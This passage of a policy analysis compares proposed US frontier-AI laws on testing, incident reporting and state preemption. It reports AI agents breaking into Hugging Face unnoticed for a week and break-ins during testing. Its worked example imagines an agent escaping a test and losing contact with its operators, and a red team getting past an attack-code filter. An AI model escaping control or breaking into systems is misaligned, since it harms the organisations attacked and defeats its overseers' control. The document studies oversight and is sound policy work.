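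S. 2938 doesn't set a standard that models must pass. A developer complies by taking part in the testing, so even a terrible result wouldn't make the release illegal. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, based on the test results. The plan could recommend licensing, and the programme would also develop options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation. Testing would therefore serve partly as research for a later law. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

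Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the third proposal, the Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061), in July 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes his plan as a NIST-led process for testing and verifying models. The bill would set up an AI Risk Board at NIST, but according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, developers would have to register each frontier model and give the NSA the model's weights and operating details at least 21 days before release. Those that did not would pay at least $100,000 for every day the model remained available.

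Warner's bill would require developers to give the government access to their models for testing. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that developers wouldn't need approval or have to add safeguards, whatever the NSA found. The government would still gain three weeks to warn hospitals or banks about a new kind of attack. Reporting safety incidents would be voluntary, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026), so the bill is stricter than the state laws on testing but weaker on incident reporting.

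| | Who tests | When | Can a bad result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private assessors | Continuously, with a report at least every six months | Only if the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Up to 30 days before release, extendable by 30 | Generally yes, until the developer carries out the NSA's recommendations |
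| S. 2938 | The Energy Department | The bill sets no testing period | No, but refusing to take part makes the release illegal |
| S. 5061 | The NSA | At least 21 days before release | No |

### One developer under two of the bills

Suppose the FRONTIER Act and the American AI Security Act have both become law as introduced. Larkfield has trained Egret, a successor to Heron, with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Over the past three years, Larkfield has earned $6 billion and spent $12 billion on AI development, so it is a very large frontier developer. Egret succeeds at 34 of Larkfield's 40 practice break-ins, well above the company's threshold of 25. Larkfield adds a filter against requests for attack code, and its red team gets past the filter in 2 of 200 attempts.

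The NSA review comes first.

1. On 1 March, Larkfield gives the NSA access to Egret. It also sends information about how it trained the model, its safety tests and its plans for release. The safety tests include the score of 34 and the two successful attacks on the filter.
2. The NSA runs its own tests. It has until 31 March, but finds that Egret is unusually good at attacking industrial equipment and takes the extension to 30 April.
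3. On 20 April it recommends that only vetted customers should be able to use Egret for security research. Larkfield changes the product and releases it on 1 May.
4. If the NSA hadn't finished by 30 April, Larkfield could have released Egret to everyone with the filter alone.

The FRONTIER Act would require more documents, most of them after the release.

| Document | What Larkfield's might contain | Who receives it | Deadline |
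|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | The threshold of 25, how Larkfield tests for it, and who can stop a release | The public | Already published; review every year |
| Transparency report | Egret's intended uses and restrictions, the score of 34, the filter and the role of outside testers | The public | By 1 May |
| Internal-use summary | The risks from Egret agents that write code on Larkfield's own servers | The Under Secretary | Normally every three months |
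| Compliance audit | A finding that staff gave Egret five attempts at each break-in, although the framework promises ten | The public, with redactions | Every year |
| Independent assessment | Egret's 9 successes in 20 attacks on the assessor's own network, and an opinion that the threshold of 25 is too lenient | The Under Secretary and Larkfield; the public gets a redacted copy | At least every six months |
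| Incident report | The date, and an explanation of how an Egret agent escaped a test and lost contact with its operators | The Under Secretary | 72 hours after Larkfield learns enough to believe it happened |

Suppose the independent assessment arrives on 1 September and recommends a threshold of 20 and closer monitoring of customers. Larkfield has until 15 September to tell the assessor what it will do. It agrees to the new threshold but rejects the monitoring as too expensive. Within a week the assessor replies that this isn't enough, and Larkfield has to send that opinion to the Under Secretary by 1 October.

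The bill would fine Larkfield for failing to send its response, but it doesn't set a fine for rejecting the advice in an honest response. The Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrective actions compulsory. Otherwise, the government's main tool is the emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could therefore operate for years despite an assessor's negative opinion, although its customers and insurers could read a redacted version of that opinion.

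The 72-hour deadline for incident reports also has a weakness. It runs from when the developer learns what happened, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* describes a letter to House leaders in which ten members of Congress pointed out that OpenAI was unaware of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face for a week. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI could have reported the break-in ten days after it happened and still met the deadline.

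The two bills would also conflict. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act makes its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law authorises the restriction and expressly refers to section 8. If the NSA held back a model because of such a risk, the developer could ask a court to set the restriction aside. To resolve the conflict, Congress would have to add a reference to section 8 to the other bill.

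### Whether federal law should replace state law

The most heated dispute is over *preemption*, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The June draft would have barred states from regulating how companies build AI models. The ban would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it, and would have covered California laws on training data and watermarks as well as safety laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

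The FRONTIER Act's preemption covers only three subjects, but it has no end date. States couldn't impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reports. They could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI, set rules for their own purchases and enforce general laws, such as those against fraud.

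A state might argue that the word "new" in the clause excludes SB 53, which was already in force. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but a court would start with the law's text. The clause bans obligations on *developers*, so California could perhaps keep rules that bind only auditors, including parts of AB 1405, while losing any that require a developer to hire one.

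Technology companies want one set of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, told a panel on 1 December that the question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not". He said inconsistent laws were especially costly for small businesses. This complaint is fair for state AI laws in general but weaker for frontier safety laws, which put their main duties on a few very large companies and differ mostly in their deadlines and audits. CCIA's chief economist has estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws as a whole, so it is a poor guide to the cost of the three frontier safety laws.

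The White House also wants to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them, and in March 2026 his administration called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In February 2026 the White House told the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and that it considered the bill "unfixable". HB 286 had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

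Its author, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican, and opposition to preemption doesn't follow party lines. In June, 203 state legislators asked Congress to remove the three-year ban from the draft. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counted 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent. The US Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

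Fiefia accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but thinks states must be able to respond as the technology changes. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told the panel (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His objection applies even more strongly to the July bill, because its ban has no end date and so relies on Congress to notice when the federal rules are outdated.

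Alan Butler, director of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that neither the president nor a federal agency can abolish state laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes his objections to the December 2025 order and a later Federal Trade Commission proposal. He thinks Congress could set a common standard, but only if it matched the strongest protections states have already adopted.

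On 19 November Trahan moved towards this position. A new summary of her bill calls for *floor preemption*, under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but those that protect people more would remain in force. The federal bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is stricter than SB 53's 15-day one, so developers in California would follow the federal deadline. Illinois could presumably keep its audits if they were stricter than the federal ones.

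In many cases, it would be less clear which law is more protective. Suppose a state requires reports within 24 hours, but only if someone has been hurt, while the federal law allows 72 hours and covers near misses. The state law has the stricter deadline, but the federal law covers more incidents. Trahan hasn't published the full text, so it isn't known who would decide. Comparing the laws one requirement at a time would avoid some of these disputes. Companies would then follow the 24-hour rule for injuries and the federal rule for everything else.

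SB 53 already gives California another way to avoid duplication. The state's Office of Emergency Services can let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by complying with a federal law that is roughly equivalent or stricter. If New York and Illinois did the same, a company could file one report instead of several, which would address much of the industry's complaint. Each state could still withdraw if the federal system stopped working.

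### Compulsory review and private testers

Trump doesn't want compulsory rules. When the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development in September, he wrote that strong regulation would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy" and called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation.

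Rep. Josh Gottheimer thinks voluntary testing can't protect national security. In the *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he called Executive Order 14409 a step in the right direction but said its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth". The ten members of Congress who wrote to House leaders, including Obernolte and Trahan, also said that voluntary reports and companies' own tests weren't enough. Warner's office said he wants a "mandatory secure testing environment" for the most advanced models.

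The summer's break-ins strengthen the case for mandatory reporting, because the public and the government depended on the companies involved to investigate and disclose them. They give less support to mandatory review before release, which would have come too late to prevent break-ins during testing. The FRONTIER Act handles such risks better because its reports and assessments also cover models that a company uses only internally.

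Supporters of compulsory rules disagree about who should test the models. Gottheimer says outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He is the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA, so he knows the agency well and may be inclined to trust it. His argument is strongest for weapons tests, because some of the questions contain secrets.

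One advantage of the FRONTIER Act's approach is that it has political support from groups that usually disagree. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that both large AI developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party audits, as Saxena reported. Private assessors may also be able to pay enough to hire people whom the government can't, and different assessors could try different methods. Because such a market may not develop properly, the bill would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on how many assessors there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

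Congress could have the NSA test a few abilities that involve secrets, such as help with nuclear weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, and have private assessors check each developer's monitoring, security and use of its own models. Each tester would then do the work it does best. A developer couldn't escape scrutiny by choosing a friendly assessor, and there would be another outside check if the NSA's review was slow or mistaken.

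### After the November elections

The Democrats' victories on 3 November changed the prospects of all these bills. From January they will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. They could then pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate, they would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take 31 more House votes and 11 more Senate votes than the Democrats have, if every member voted.

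Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote on a combined package in December. The bill doesn't appear to have reached the floor by early December. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to her changes to the bill. Her revision would let states set stricter rules than the federal ones (floor preemption), widen incident reporting, and require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. These changes could make it easier to win over Democrats who dislike overriding state laws, but they give up much of what industry wanted from the bill. The trade group CCIA was already absent from the nine organisations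 that Trahan's office quoted in support of the bill in July.

Losing Obernolte would matter more in the Senate than in the House. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, and any bill will need Republican votes to become law under Trump. Gottheimer's bill also has a Republican partner, and Republicans may find its narrower focus on national security easier to accept, although it would impose the compulsory review that Trump's executive order ruled out. Gottheimer said the new Congress could act early on national security and critical infrastructure.

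Trahan's bill will also compete with proposals from her own party. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, has won a seat in the House and wants independently verified safety standards, with fines for breaking them. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed requiring prompt reports of incidents, including failures of important safeguards. Other members want to ban the development of superintelligence.

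Fiefia, who won a seat in the Utah Senate, plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session. New York's law takes effect on 1 January, so the largest developers will have reporting duties in both New York and California before the new Congress has voted on any of the federal bills.
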